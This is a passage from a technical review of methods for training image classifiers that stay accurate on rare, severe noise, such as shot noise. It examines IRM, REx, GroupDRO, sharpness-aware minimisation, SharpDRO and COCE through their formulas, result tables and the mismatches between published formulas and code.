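Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM for clues that are more reliable in some groups than in others. If 80% of the cows in one collection stand on grass and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass varies, whereas the shape of a cow does not. IRM looks for features that allow one final classifier to be the best possible in every group. The practical version minimises

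Σ [ Lₛ + λ · (slope of Lₛ with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

where w is a single number that multiplies all the network's output scores. If changing w would lower the loss in some group, the slope is not zero and the network pays a penalty. With cross-entropy, a smaller w makes the probabilities less extreme. The penalty therefore discourages overconfidence at severity 5 if the network is overconfident there, but it does not directly reward accuracy.

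Shot noise doesn't fit IRM's main assumption well, because it adds no misleading clue like the grass. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), which introduced REx, argues that IRM should not improve on ERM when the groups contain different inputs but any given input has the same answer in every group. This is roughly true of noise levels if the noise level is visible in the picture. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that IRM's main guarantee is also limited to linear models and sufficiently diverse groups.

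REx assumes that differences between the training groups indicate how conditions will change in use, possibly to a greater extent. It therefore penalises unequal losses:

Σ Lₛ + λ · variance of the Lₛ

If the loss is 2.3 at severity 5 and 0.1 at each of the five cleaner levels, the mean is 0.47. The penalty changes each level's effective weight from 1 to 1 + λ(Lₛ − 0.47)/3, which is 1 + 0.61λ for severity 5 and 1 − 0.12λ for the cleaner levels. If λ exceeds about 8, the weight of the cleaner levels becomes negative, and training raises their loss.

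Raising a low loss can help if the network relies on a misleading clue, but it is harmful if the losses differ because one group contains less information, as with shot noise. According to the REx paper, the method cannot distinguish a poor fit from inherent noise and may produce equally bad predictions everywhere.

Extreme imbalance weakens both methods. The formulas give every level equal weight, but severity 5 has so few images that its average loss and slope are unreliable. Both penalties also approach zero when the network fits every training image, because all the losses and slopes do. Huang and colleagues argue that the most common noise levels end up determining which features the network treats as stable.

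### Methods without severity labels

Just Train Twice (JTT) first trains a network briefly in the ordinary way and lists the training images it misclassifies. It then trains a second network, giving those images several times as much weight. The method assumes that the first network's errors come largely from the rare group.

This assumption fails with the Poisson severity shares. If the first network's errors were distributed across severity levels like ERM's test errors on CIFAR-10 with shot noise, severity 5 would account for only 0.9% of them and clean images for 30%, because clean images are far more common. JTT would mostly give more weight to images that are difficult for other reasons. If the first round lasted too long, the network would fit all the images and the list would be empty.

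Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) also starts with an ordinary network. It divides the training images into groups so that this network violates IRM's condition as strongly as possible, then trains a new network on these groups with IRM or a similar method. This approach depends on the first network relying on an unreliable clue and on the division revealing that clue. When fewer than 0.4% of the images are severely noisy, the division may instead follow a more common difference, such as object size.

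### Results on rare shot noise

Huang and colleagues compared all these methods on training sets with the Poisson severity shares. The table gives accuracy on test images with shot noise at severity 5.

| Method | Needs severity labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 78.8% | 47.3% | 64.6% |
| GroupDRO | yes | 78.3% | 49.3% | 65.4% |
| IRM | yes | 79.1% | 48.3% | 62.5% |
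| REx | yes | 80.5% | 48.1% | 64.0% |
| JTT | no | 79.8% | 48.6% | 65.0% |
| EIIL | no | 78.5% | 49.5% | 64.4% |

GroupDRO scored 0.5 points below ERM on CIFAR-10, 2.0 above it on CIFAR-100 and 0.8 above it on ImageNet-30. No method was best on all three datasets, and the six averages lie within 1.2 points of one another. On ImageNet-30 at severity 4, IRM and REx scored 68.5% and 70.6%, clearly below ERM's 75.4%.

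It is hard to tell which of these differences are real. Each score is an average of three training runs, with a reported standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.04. If the deviations are in percentage points, 0.01 is one image in a test set of 10,000, which is implausibly little variation between runs. If they are fractions, they equal 1 to 4 percentage points, and most of the differences in the table could be chance.

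GroupDRO beat ERM at severity 5 in 10 of 12 comparisons, which covered shot noise, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and snow on the three datasets. Its average lead over all 12 was 0.8 points. These results suggest that reweighting helps slightly, but far less than Sagawa and colleagues measured.

One likely reason is the training setup. Huang and colleagues trained every network for 200 passes with a weight decay of 0.0005, much closer to Sagawa and colleagues' standard setting than to their strong penalties. The weight decay values are not strictly comparable, because their effect also depends on the learning rate and the network. Still, a large network trained for a long time with mild weight decay can fit every image, and that is when the level weights matter least. The results are therefore little guide to how well GroupDRO would do on shot noise with a strong penalty or early stopping.

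Giving more weight to the worst noise levels also had less room to improve accuracy. A waterbird on land is as visible as one on water, so a network that stops relying on the background can recognise it. Shot noise, however, removes information from the image. ERM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by 13.7 points between clean images and severity 5, and no weighting can recover the part of that drop caused by lost information.

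Huang and colleagues explain GroupDRO's weak results differently. They argue that training hard on a few severely corrupted images produces a network whose loss rises sharply when its weights change slightly, and that this sensitivity leads to errors on new images. SharpDRO adds a penalty for this sensitivity.

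## Flattening the loss on the worst noise levels

SharpDRO combines GroupDRO's weighting of noise levels with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network so that its loss stays low even when its parameters change slightly. In theory, such a network should also make fewer errors on new images.

### Sharpness and the SAM update

The sharpness of a loss L at network weights θ is the largest rise that a small change ε in the weights can cause:

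sharpness = max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of [L(θ + ε) − L(θ)]

Here ‖ε‖ is the length of the change, or L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and ρ is the greatest length allowed. Suppose a network has a single weight θ and a loss of ½h(θ − θ₀)². The loss has its minimum at θ₀ and rises more steeply on either side when the curvature h is larger. The sharpness at the minimum is ½hρ². With ρ = 0.05, the sharpness is 0.00125 for h = 1 and 0.125 for h = 100.

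The usual argument for flat minima is that the loss on new images resembles a slightly shifted copy of the loss on the training images. If the shift moves the minimum by 0.1, a network at the training minimum has a loss on new images of 0.005 when the curvature h is 1, but 0.5 when h is 100.

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed minimising the highest loss near θ instead of the loss at θ itself:

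minimise over θ: max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε)

Finding the worst change exactly would take too long in a network with millions of weights, so SAM treats the loss near θ as a straight slope. Let g be the gradient of the loss at θ. For a small change,

L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + g·ε

The product g·ε equals ‖g‖ times ‖ε‖ times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when ε points in the same direction as g and has the full length ρ. The worst change is therefore

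ε* = ρ·g/‖g‖

and it raises the loss by about ρ‖g‖. A SAM training step has two parts:

1. Compute the gradient g at θ and move the weights to θ + ε*.
2. Compute the gradient g′ there, return to θ and update the weights to θ − ηg′, where η is the learning rate.

To a first approximation, g′ is the gradient of L + ρ‖g‖, so SAM lowers the loss and also favours weights where the loss is less steep. It needs two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the training time.

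### Applying SAM to the worst levels

To support their explanation of GroupDRO's weak results, Huang and colleagues measured sharpness at each severity level during training and found that it increased with severity. This does not show that sharpness causes the errors, since with cross-entropy, noisy images tend to have larger gradients, and so greater sharpness, simply because the network is less sure about them.

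Applying SAM to the whole training set does little for rare images, because common images determine the direction of SAM's perturbation, ε*. Suppose a network has only two weights. The loss on the common images rises with the first weight at a slope of 1, and the loss on the severe images rises with the second at a slope of 10. If severe images make up 0.37% of the data, the average gradient is about (0.996, 0.037). With ρ = 0.05, the perturbation raises the loss on the severe images by only 0.02, although an equally long step along the second weight alone would raise it by 0.5. If both kinds of image count equally in the average, the gradient is (0.5, 5), and the perturbation raises the loss on the severe images by almost the full 0.5.

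SharpDRO therefore uses the same level weights qₛ for both the loss Lₛ and the sharpness Rₛ at each severity level:

minimise over θ: Σ qₛLₛ(θ) + Σ qₛRₛ(θ)

When severity labels are available, each training step first increases the weights of the noise levels with high loss, as in GroupDRO. It then computes the perturbation from the weighted loss and updates the network.

The objective is simpler than it looks. Write L_q for the weighted loss. With one perturbation ε* for the whole weighted loss, the two terms add up to

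L_q(θ) + [L_q(θ + ε*) − L_q(θ)] = L_q(θ + ε*)

SharpDRO is SAM applied to GroupDRO's weighted loss. The two terms would have separate effects only if they had different weights. The weights on the noise levels depend on the losses at θ, not at θ + ε*, so SharpDRO does not target the level that the perturbation affects most.

### Three versions of the perturbation

The published formulas for ε* are inconsistent. The main text gives ρ·sign(g), which moves every weight up or down by ρ. This solves a different problem, in which each weight may change independently by up to ρ. It violates the stated limit on ‖ε‖, because with n weights its length is ρ√n. The network in the experiments has about 1.5 million weights, so with ρ = 0.05 the perturbation would have a length of about 60 instead of 0.05.

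The sign may come from a longer form of the correct formula. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, writes SAM's perturbation as ρ·sign(g)·|g|/‖g‖, which equals ρ·g/‖g‖. Dropping the factor |g|/‖g‖ leaves ρ·sign(g).

The appendix uses ρ·g, which points in the right direction but has length ρ‖g‖. The table compares the three versions for two weights with g = (3, 4) and ρ = 0.05.

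| Version | Perturbation | Length | Approximate rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution to the stated problem, ρ·g/‖g‖ | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Main text, ρ·sign(g) | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Appendix, ρ·g | (0.15, 0.20) | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The appendix version also fades as training proceeds. If the gradient shrinks to a hundredth of its size, so does the perturbation, whereas SAM's keeps its length of 0.05. A result proved for one version therefore need not hold for another. (A later section examines the public code.)

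### Finding the worst images without severity labels

When the severity labels are unknown, SharpDRO gives each image its own weight, based on how far the network's confidence falls when SAM perturbs the weights:

ωᵢ = max f(θ; xᵢ) − max f(θ + ε*; xᵢ)

where f(θ; xᵢ) is the list of probabilities for image xᵢ and "max" picks the largest. The program then divides each ωᵢ by the average. If confidence falls from 98% to 96% on a clean image and from 70% to 50% on a noisy one, the scores are 0.02 and 0.20 and the final weights are 0.18 and 1.82. SAM computes the perturbed predictions anyway, so the scores add almost no cost, and there is no need to train a second network as in JTT.

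Huang and colleagues checked the scores on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise after 30 passes through the data. More severely corrupted images tended to have higher scores, but the scores overlapped between noise levels. The scores also shrink as the network learns the difficult images.

Perturbing the model's weights can raise its confidence in an image, which makes the image's score negative. With scores of 0.2 and −0.1, the average is 0.05 and the final loss weights are 4 and −2, so training would push up the loss on the second image. The published formula has no safeguard against this. The score also doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct, so a confident and stable mistake gets little weight.

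An image can be too noisy to get a high score. With ten categories, the highest probability is always at least 10%, so if the network's confidence in a very noisy image is 12%, that confidence can fall by at most two percentage points. The score therefore works best for images that the network recognises only precariously, and may miss those it does not recognise at all.

### What the convergence theorem requires

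Huang and colleagues also prove a theorem about SharpDRO's training. Let L*(θ) be the loss under the worst possible level weights, which is the loss of the worst severity level. Over T steps with M images per batch, the average squared length of the gradient of L* is at most a constant times

κ²/√(MT), with κ = l/μ

Here l limits how fast the gradient can change, and μ comes from a condition on the level weights. Quadrupling the number of steps halves the bound. A small gradient means that training has nearly settled, but the network may still misclassify new images. The theorem also does not guarantee a flat solution, because L* leaves out sharpness.

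The paper adds that reaching an ε-stationary point takes about 1/ε² steps, where ε is now a small number. Its appendix defines such a point by the length of the gradient, but the theorem bounds the squared length, so it gives 1/ε⁴ steps under that definition.

The condition on the level weights, named after Polyak and Łojasiewicz, requires a number μ > 0 such that for every θ and q

‖∇_q L‖² ≥ 2μ·[max over q of L − L]

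where ∇_q L is the gradient with respect to the level weights. The further the level weights are from the worst case, the more steeply the loss has to change with them. But the loss Σ qₛLₛ is linear in the level weights, so its gradient is simply the list of losses, whatever q is.

If q could take any values, the loss would have no maximum and the condition would fail. GroupDRO avoids this by keeping the weights non-negative with a sum of 1, although the update rule in the proof does not impose these limits. Even with these limits, the condition can fail. Suppose that one level has a loss of m, the others have zero loss, and q puts all its weight on one of the others. The condition then becomes m² ≥ 2μm, or m ≥ 2μ. Training pushes m towards zero, and a large network can get very close, so no fixed μ works throughout training. A tiny μ only delays the failure and makes κ², and therefore the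 bound, very large.

The proof also assumes that the worst-case level weights change smoothly with θ, but with a linear loss they jump. If two levels have losses of 0.50 and 0.49, the worst case puts all the weight on the first, and a slight change in the network can move all of it to the second. A quadratic penalty on uneven level weights would remove these jumps, but SharpDRO's objective doesn't include one. The theorem is even less relevant to training without severity labels, where the image weights are based on confidence and do not maximise the loss.

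Finally, the theorem requires ρ ≤ η/(2l), where l is an upper bound on the curvature of the loss. The experiments use ρ = 0.05 and a learning rate of η = 0.03, so l could be at most 0.3, but the curvature in real networks is often far higher than that. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), training on all images at once raises the largest curvature to about 2/η, which is 67 here and would limit ρ to about 0.0002. This comparison is rough, because training in small batches usually leads to lower curvature and the theorem's ρ multiplies an unnormalised gradient. Still, the experiments very probably fall outside the theorem's conditions.

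With a fixed ρ, SAM may never settle at a minimum. For the loss ½hθ², the standard SAM update can end up alternating forever between a and −a, where a = ηhρ/(2 − ηh). *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima* (2023) describes this limitation. SAM can still be useful, since a network can classify well without reaching an exact minimum, but the case for SharpDRO rests on experiments rather than on the theorem.

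### Accuracy on rare shot noise

Huang and colleagues compared SharpDRO with its rivals on training sets with the Poisson severity shares, in three runs of 200 passes each. They used a Wide ResNet-28-2, a convolutional network with 28 layers and twice the standard width. The table gives the accuracy of SharpDRO and the best rival in each setting on shot noise at severity 5.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 |
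|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 78.8% | 47.3% | 64.6% |
| Best rival with severity labels | 80.5% (REx) | 49.3% (GroupDRO) | 65.4% (GroupDRO) |
| SharpDRO with severity labels | 83.3% | 51.6% | 67.9% |
| Best rival without severity labels | 79.8% (JTT) | 49.5% (EIIL) | 65.0% (JTT) |
| SharpDRO without severity labels | 81.7% | 52.7% | 68.0% |

With severity labels, SharpDRO beat the best rival by 2.8, 2.3 and 2.5 percentage points. It beat ERM by 3.3 to 4.5 points, so at least some of ERM's errors came from training rather than from information lost in the noise. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed on CIFAR-10 (92.4% vs. 92.5% for ERM) and rose by more than a point on the other two datasets. Balanced accuracy, the average over all six levels, rose from 87.3% to 88.5% on CIFAR-10, from 59.0% to 62.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 79.2% to 81.4% on ImageNet-30.

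Without severity labels, SharpDRO led by 1.9 to 3.2 points. On CIFAR-100, this version did 1.1 points better than the one with labels. Either the confidence scores identify useful images that the severity labels miss, or differences of about a point are partly due to chance.

Huang and colleagues emphasise that SharpDRO's lead grows with severity. For shot noise, this is clearest on CIFAR-10, where SharpDRO trailed the best rival by 0.1 points on clean images and led by 2.8 at severity 5. On CIFAR-100, however, its lead was 1.6 points on clean images, 3.0 at severity 3, 0.2 at severity 4 and 2.3 at severity 5.

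The results for Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and snow support those for shot noise. With severity labels, SharpDRO had the highest accuracy at severity 5 in all 12 combinations of corruption and dataset, leading by 0.8 to 4.2 points, with an average of 2.4. Chance could account for much of the lead in any one combination, but it is unlikely to explain a lead in all 12.

SharpDRO's reported standard deviations are as hard to interpret as its rivals'. *Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty* (2025) reports spreads of 0.26 and 0.37 points for one of its methods on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, even though averaging over 15 corruptions should reduce the variation. The values for SharpDRO with labels, 0.01 to 0.03, are therefore even less likely to be percentage points. If they are fractions, SharpDRO's leads on shot noise are about two to three times their standard error,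 which is suggestive but not conclusive with only three runs.

### Which part of the method helps

Huang and colleagues tested what each part of SharpDRO contributes by removing the parts one at a time, using CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise. Without the level weights, SharpDRO becomes SAM, and without the perturbation it becomes GroupDRO.

| Method | Clean | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
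| ERM | 90.9% | 85.9% | 78.8% |
| SAM | 93.2% | 82.1% | 75.4% |
| GroupDRO | 90.2% | 84.3% | 78.2% |
| SharpDRO | 92.9% | 88.4% | 84.7% |

SAM had the highest accuracy on clean images, but at severity 5 it was 3.4 points below ERM. GroupDRO was also slightly below ERM at that severity, while the two methods combined were 5.9 points above it. This fits the explanation that SAM alone flattens the loss mainly for common images, and that the level weights shift this flattening to the rare ones.

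SAM's perturbation also makes it harder to reduce the training loss to zero, which may be what gives the level weights an effect. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, GroupDRO became far more effective when a strong penalty or early stopping prevented a perfect fit to the training images. Huang and colleagues did not test GroupDRO with either.

SAM's poor result on noisy images is unusual. In *Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty*, networks including a Wide ResNet-28-2 were consistently more accurate on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C when trained with SAM than without it. Those scores average over many corruptions and severities, so they do not contradict the poor result at severity 5, but they suggest that it may depend on the unusual mix of training images. Huang and colleagues left SAM out of their main comparisons because it had done worse than ERM, so their shot-noise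 tables do not show how it performs.

Huang and colleagues tried values of ρ from 0.01 to 2 and found that larger ones improved accuracy on severe noise but reduced it on mild noise. They suggest a large ρ for small, difficult datasets. But the straight-line approximation becomes less accurate as ρ grows, and in Harwani's experiments the benefit of SAM declined once ρ was too large. Tuning ρ for severity 5 is difficult when the validation set contains so few images at that level.

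SharpDRO takes about as long to train as SAM, which is about twice as long as ordinary training (ERM). Every method in the comparisons was trained for 200 passes, so SharpDRO had about twice as much training time as ERM. More time might not help ERM, since it can already fit the training images. Huang and colleagues note that SharpDRO could use existing, faster variants of SAM.

More importantly, Huang and colleagues did not compare SharpDRO with even sampling. The corruptions are simulated, so they could have drawn each severity equally often and made new severe images in every pass. They also did not test drawing equally from the existing groups, which accounted for most of GroupDRO's gain over ERM on Sagawa and colleagues' image datasets. Their results show that SharpDRO has an advantage when severe images are scarce and no more can be made, but not that it is the best response to simulated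 noise.

The tests used the same type of noise and severity levels as the training images, so they also do not show whether a flatter loss helps with a different sensor, another type of noise or light levels beyond the training range.

### Do flat minima cause better generalisation?

There is some theoretical reason to expect a link between flatness and resistance to noise. Take a linear model with weights w and an image x. Adding noise δ to the image changes the output by w·δ. Changing the weights by

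Δ = (w·δ/‖x‖²)·x

has exactly the same effect. For a grey CIFAR-10 picture and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, roughly that of severity 5 in CIFAR-10-C, the typical length of Δ is only about 0.4% of the length of w. A model whose loss barely rises under such small weight changes should therefore also tolerate the noise. But each noisy image corresponds to a different Δ, whereas SAM applies one change to a whole batch.

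Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, extended this correspondence to neural networks. They measured the flatness of networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different kinds of data augmentation. AugMix and PixMix, which both blend altered or additional images into each picture, led to flatter minima by all three measures. They also reduced the error on CIFAR-10-C from 30.5% to 15.2% with AugMix and 10.6% with PixMix.

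DeepAugment, which alters images with a neural network, is a counterexample from the same experiments. It gave by far the flattest minimum on one measure and a flatter one than ordinary training on another, but its error was 31.9%, slightly worse than ordinary training. The augmentations that did help may have improved flatness and accuracy separately.

*Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) proves an upper bound on the error under distribution shift that grows with sharpness. The part of the proof that involves sharpness applies to networks with one hidden layer, where the first layer is random and only the second is trained. The theorem does not give a lower bound on the error, so it does not show that a sharp network must do badly.

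Some measures of sharpness also depend on how the network's weights are scaled, even when its predictions stay the same. In a network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, multiplying the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but makes the curvature with respect to the second layer's weights 100 times as large. Other measures avoid this problem, but *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) concludes that even these are poor indicators of generalisation across modern networks. It found a positive relationship in some narrower settings, such as certain ResNets on CIFAR-10, which are similar to the networks used to test SharpDRO.

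With cross-entropy, a network can also flatten its loss just by becoming more confident. For two categories, the curvature of the loss with respect to the score is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. It falls from 0.09 at p = 0.9 to 0.001 at p = 0.999, even if the network has memorised the images. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) proves for a simple network that flatness alone cannot ensure generalisation, although flatness together with low-confidence predictions can.

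Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, tested the link between flatness and accuracy with ten matched training runs per setting. Matched networks started from the same weights and saw the images in the same order, but differed in whether they were trained with SAM, data augmentation or weight decay. Networks trained with these methods often ended in sharper minima than networks trained without them, yet classified new and corrupted images better. SAM can therefore improve accuracy without leading to a flatter minimum.

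A simpler experiment by Mason-Williams and colleagues suggests why a good solution can be sharp. They trained small networks to separate points on two concentric circles. As they moved the circles closer together, the minima became sharper, although every network still classified all the test points correctly. A classifier may likewise need a tight boundary between similar dog breeds, and the resulting sharpness would not mean it had memorised its training images.

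The most direct evidence that flat minima are not enough for generalisation comes from Harwani, who trained small networks to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 97 or 113. Such networks can memorise the training sums long before they learn the rule. In 180 runs with SAM but no weight decay, the networks reached by far the flattest minima, but none learned the rule. With weight decay, 99% of 200 runs learned it, despite sharper minima. Adding SAM to weight decay let the networks learn the rule in as few as a quarter of the passes through the data, but each pass took about twice the computation.

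The result suggests that SAM may depend on other forms of regularisation, although arithmetic is very different from recognising noisy photographs. Huang and colleagues used weight decay in all their networks, so weight decay does not explain SharpDRO's lead, but SharpDRO might do worse without it.

SAM has also helped with corrupted training data in other fields. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, used it to train simulated robots from recorded movements, 30% of which contained errors. With random errors, SAM raised the average score of one standard method from 34.5 to 44.4. It raised the average of a method already designed to resist corruption from 34.0 to 39.5, but lowered that method's score in one of the six tests from 26.9 to 19.6. The results varied widely between runs, and the best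 ρ differed from task to task.

SharpDRO's gains could therefore be real even if flatness does not cause them. Huang and colleagues report that its gradients on validation images were smaller than those of the methods it was compared with, and nearly equal across severities. But more accurate and confident predictions also produce smaller gradients, so the small gradients could be a result of SharpDRO's better accuracy rather than its cause. A better test would compare SharpDRO with GroupDRO under strong weight decay on the same shot-noise images, using a measure of sharpness that does not change when the layers are rescaled. If GroupDRO reached the same accuracy in a sharper minimum, flatness would not be necessary for the gain.

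## What SharpDRO's code does, and an alternative without severity labels

SharpDRO's public code differs from the method its paper describes. In *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Soft Ascent-Descent*, Holland and Hamada (2024) wrote out the update that the March 2023 version of the code performs. They also proposed an alternative, COCE, which needs no severity labels and only one gradient per step. Their 2025 revision, *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Loss Concentration*, changed COCE's settings and reached partly different results.

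### The update in the code

For each batch of images, the code takes five steps:

1. Compute the ordinary gradient g, averaged over all the images in the batch.
2. Update the level weights qₛ from the current losses, as GroupDRO does, with β = 0.01.
3. Move the network's weights from θ to θ + ρ·g/‖g‖.
4. Compute the gradient of the weighted loss there, G = Σ qₛ∇Lₛ.
5. Return to θ and update the weights to θ − α(g + G), where α is the learning rate.

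The perturbation in step 3 has SAM's standard form and length ρ, which matches neither of the paper's inconsistent formulas. The code computes it from the gradient of the average loss, but the published objective requires the gradient of the weighted loss. The code also adds g to the final update, although the objective contains only the weighted loss.

Huang and colleagues mention in their supplement that they add the stored gradient back. The extra gradient may have arisen because they left out the subtraction in the published sharpness term. Without it, the objective would be a sum of two losses, much as in the code.

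The direction of the perturbation matters because common images dominate g. In the earlier example of a network with two weights, such a step barely raised the loss on severe images. To a first approximation, G is the gradient of

L_q + ρ·(slope of L_q in the direction of g)

with that direction held fixed. The published objective penalises the slope in the steepest direction instead. The code therefore flattens the loss on severe images mainly along directions that matter to common ones, which weakens the paper's explanation of why SharpDRO works.

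The extra gradient keeps common images influential. When the level weights are equal, clean images have 27% of the total weight in g + G and severity 5 images have 8.5%, whereas each group has 17% in GroupDRO. Even if GroupDRO's weights all moved to severity 5, half of the total weight in g + G would still follow the natural mix. This may help explain why SharpDRO lost so little accuracy on clean images.

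It also complicates the ablation study, because removing the perturbation from the code leaves the sum of the ordinary and GroupDRO gradients rather than GroupDRO alone. Huang and colleagues do not report results for that sum. If their scores come from this code, part of SharpDRO's 6.5-point lead over GroupDRO at severity 5 could come from adding the ordinary gradient. Adding two gradients can make each step up to twice as long as in ordinary training (ERM) at the same learning rate, and it roughly halves the strength of weight decay relative to the loss.

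Rare images make G erratic. In a batch with 37 clean images and one at severity 5, equal level weights give the severity-5 image as much influence on G as all the clean ones together. It affects the update even if noise has made it unrecognisable.

Holland and Hamada found no code for the version of SharpDRO that works without severity labels. The one-line description of a later port to another programming framework, on the code-sharing platform OpenI, doesn't mention that version. The public code therefore doesn't show how the program handled the negative image weights that the published formula allows.

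### Pulling every loss towards a threshold

SharpDRO aims at the severity level with the highest loss. COCE tries to give all images similar losses. If every image's loss is close to the same value, the average at every severity level is close to it too, and the program does not need to know which image belongs to which level. (The reverse is not true, since images can have very different losses even if the averages at all levels are equal.)

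COCE first transforms each image's loss ℓ into T(ℓ), which can stress large values, and then penalises the distance between T(ℓ) and a threshold η. (Earlier formulas used η for the learning rate.) Training minimises

COCE = average of d(T(ℓ) − η), where d(u) = √(u² + 1) − 1

The penalty d is zero when T equals η, grows like u²/2 close to that point and becomes almost a straight line further away. By the chain rule, it multiplies the gradient of each image's loss by

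T′(ℓ) · (T − η) / √((T − η)² + 1)

If T is below η, this factor is negative and the training step raises the image's loss. Suppose η is 0.5 and T is the loss. An image with a loss of 0.2, which corresponds to a probability of 82% for the correct category, has a factor of −0.29, so training raises its loss with 29% of the usual strength. An image with a loss of 2.3 has a factor of 0.87, so training lowers its loss almost as strongly as usual. The target loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 61%, which is enough for a correct classification.

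The reversal stops a large network from driving every training loss to zero. Sagawa and colleagues achieved something similar with strong penalties and early stopping, which made GroupDRO much more effective. An existing technique, Flooding, also reverses training below a threshold, but it applies the threshold only to the average loss. Two images with losses of 0 and 1 average 0.5, so they would satisfy Flooding at η = 0.5, but COCE would penalise both.

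### Conditional value-at-risk and exponential tilting

The transformation T comes from a family of risk measures known as optimized certainty equivalents (the "OCE" in COCE; the C stands for "concentrated"). Its general form is

T(ℓ) = c + φ(ℓ − c)

where c is the number that minimises the average of T, and the function φ determines how much large losses count. Lee, Park and Shin, in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, list several members of this family, including the two below.

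Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst losses, for example the worst half. If v is the median loss, the formula in *Concentration Bounds for Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Estimation* (2024) gives, for the worst half,

CVaR = v + 2 · average of max(0, ℓ − v)

If four images have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 2.3, and v is 0.1, the excesses over v are 0, 0, 0.2 and 2.2, which average 0.6. CVaR is then 0.1 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.3, the average of the two largest losses. Images below v contribute no gradient of their own, and the gradients of images above v count double.

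Holland and Hamada's 2024 version uses this setting. It has limited effect with the Poisson severity shares, because it can at most double the influence of severity 5, from 0.37% to 0.74%. A stricter setting that kept only the worst 1% would leave one image in each batch of 100.

Exponential tilting uses φ(u) = (e^(γu) − 1)/γ, where γ sets the emphasis. The average of T is smallest when the average of e^(γ(ℓ−c)) equals 1, which gives

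c = (1/γ) · ln(average of e^(γℓ))

Minimising this quantity weights each image's gradient in proportion to e^(γℓ). An image with a loss of 2.3 counts 9 times as much as one with a loss of 0.1 when γ = 1, but only 1.25 times as much when γ = 0.1. Unlike GroupDRO's exponential weights, these do not accumulate from step to step.

The 2025 revision uses a simplified form of tilting, T = exp(0.1ℓ). The table shows the factor by which COCE multiplies an image's gradient when η = 0.4. For CVaR, the median loss is assumed to be 0.1 and treated as fixed.

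| Loss | No transformation | CVaR, worst half | exp(0.1ℓ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| 2.3 | 0.88 | 1.94 | 0.08 |

With exp(0.1ℓ), no step reverses, because a loss cannot be negative and T is therefore at least 1, while the thresholds in the experiments are at most 0.5. This variant gives difficult images somewhat more weight, about 1.6 times as much at a loss of 2.3 as at 0.05. It also shrinks all gradients to between 5% and 8% of their usual size. With the learning rate unchanged, the network would take much smaller steps, which could affect accuracy regardless of the weighting.

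Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) warn in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that outliers can undermine DRO, as do Kumar and colleagues. COCE offers some protection because the slope of d never exceeds 1. CVaR for the worst half gives an image's gradient at most twice its weight in an ordinary average, however large the image's loss. Full exponential tilting with γ = 1 has no such limit, and a mislabelled image with a loss of 7 would count about 1,000 times as much as one with a loss near zero.

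### The link to sharpness

COCE computes no perturbation, but a reversed step followed by a normal one can have a similar effect to SAM. Suppose that the loss on an image is below η and that one step uphill, of size α, takes it above η. The next step goes downhill from the new position. If both steps use the same loss L and have their lengths rescaled to cancel the factor from d, the total change in the weights is

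−α · [∇L(θ + α∇L(θ)) − ∇L(θ)] ≈ −(α²/2) · ∇‖∇L(θ)‖²

The two steps together therefore move the network towards weights where the loss is less steep. For a single weight θ with the loss ½hθ², the uphill step multiplies θ by 1 + αh and the downhill step multiplies it by 1 − αh. If αh = 0.1, the two steps multiply θ by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, which moves it slightly closer to the minimum.

In practice, successive steps use different images, and Holland and Hamada show that the difference between the gradients then measures sensitivity to the data as well as to the weights. Their proof requires rescaled step lengths and a loss that crosses the threshold in a single step, while their experiments use an ordinary learning-rate schedule. The exp(0.1ℓ) variant takes no uphill steps, so this mechanism cannot explain any benefit it has.

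### Large and small networks

Holland and Hamada tested ERM, SharpDRO and COCE on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-30 with Gaussian noise, and gave the severity labels only to SharpDRO. They copied the training settings of Huang and colleagues, including a schedule that appears only in the code and cuts the learning rate to a fifth of its current value three times. The 2024 version reports three runs per setting, with six values each for COCE's threshold and SharpDRO's ρ.

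On the Wide ResNet-28-2 that Huang and colleagues used, COCE's balanced accuracy was clearly higher than ERM's and competitive with SharpDRO's, so severity labels and a second gradient brought little or no advantage here. COCE took half as many gradient computations as SharpDRO and was not very sensitive to the threshold.

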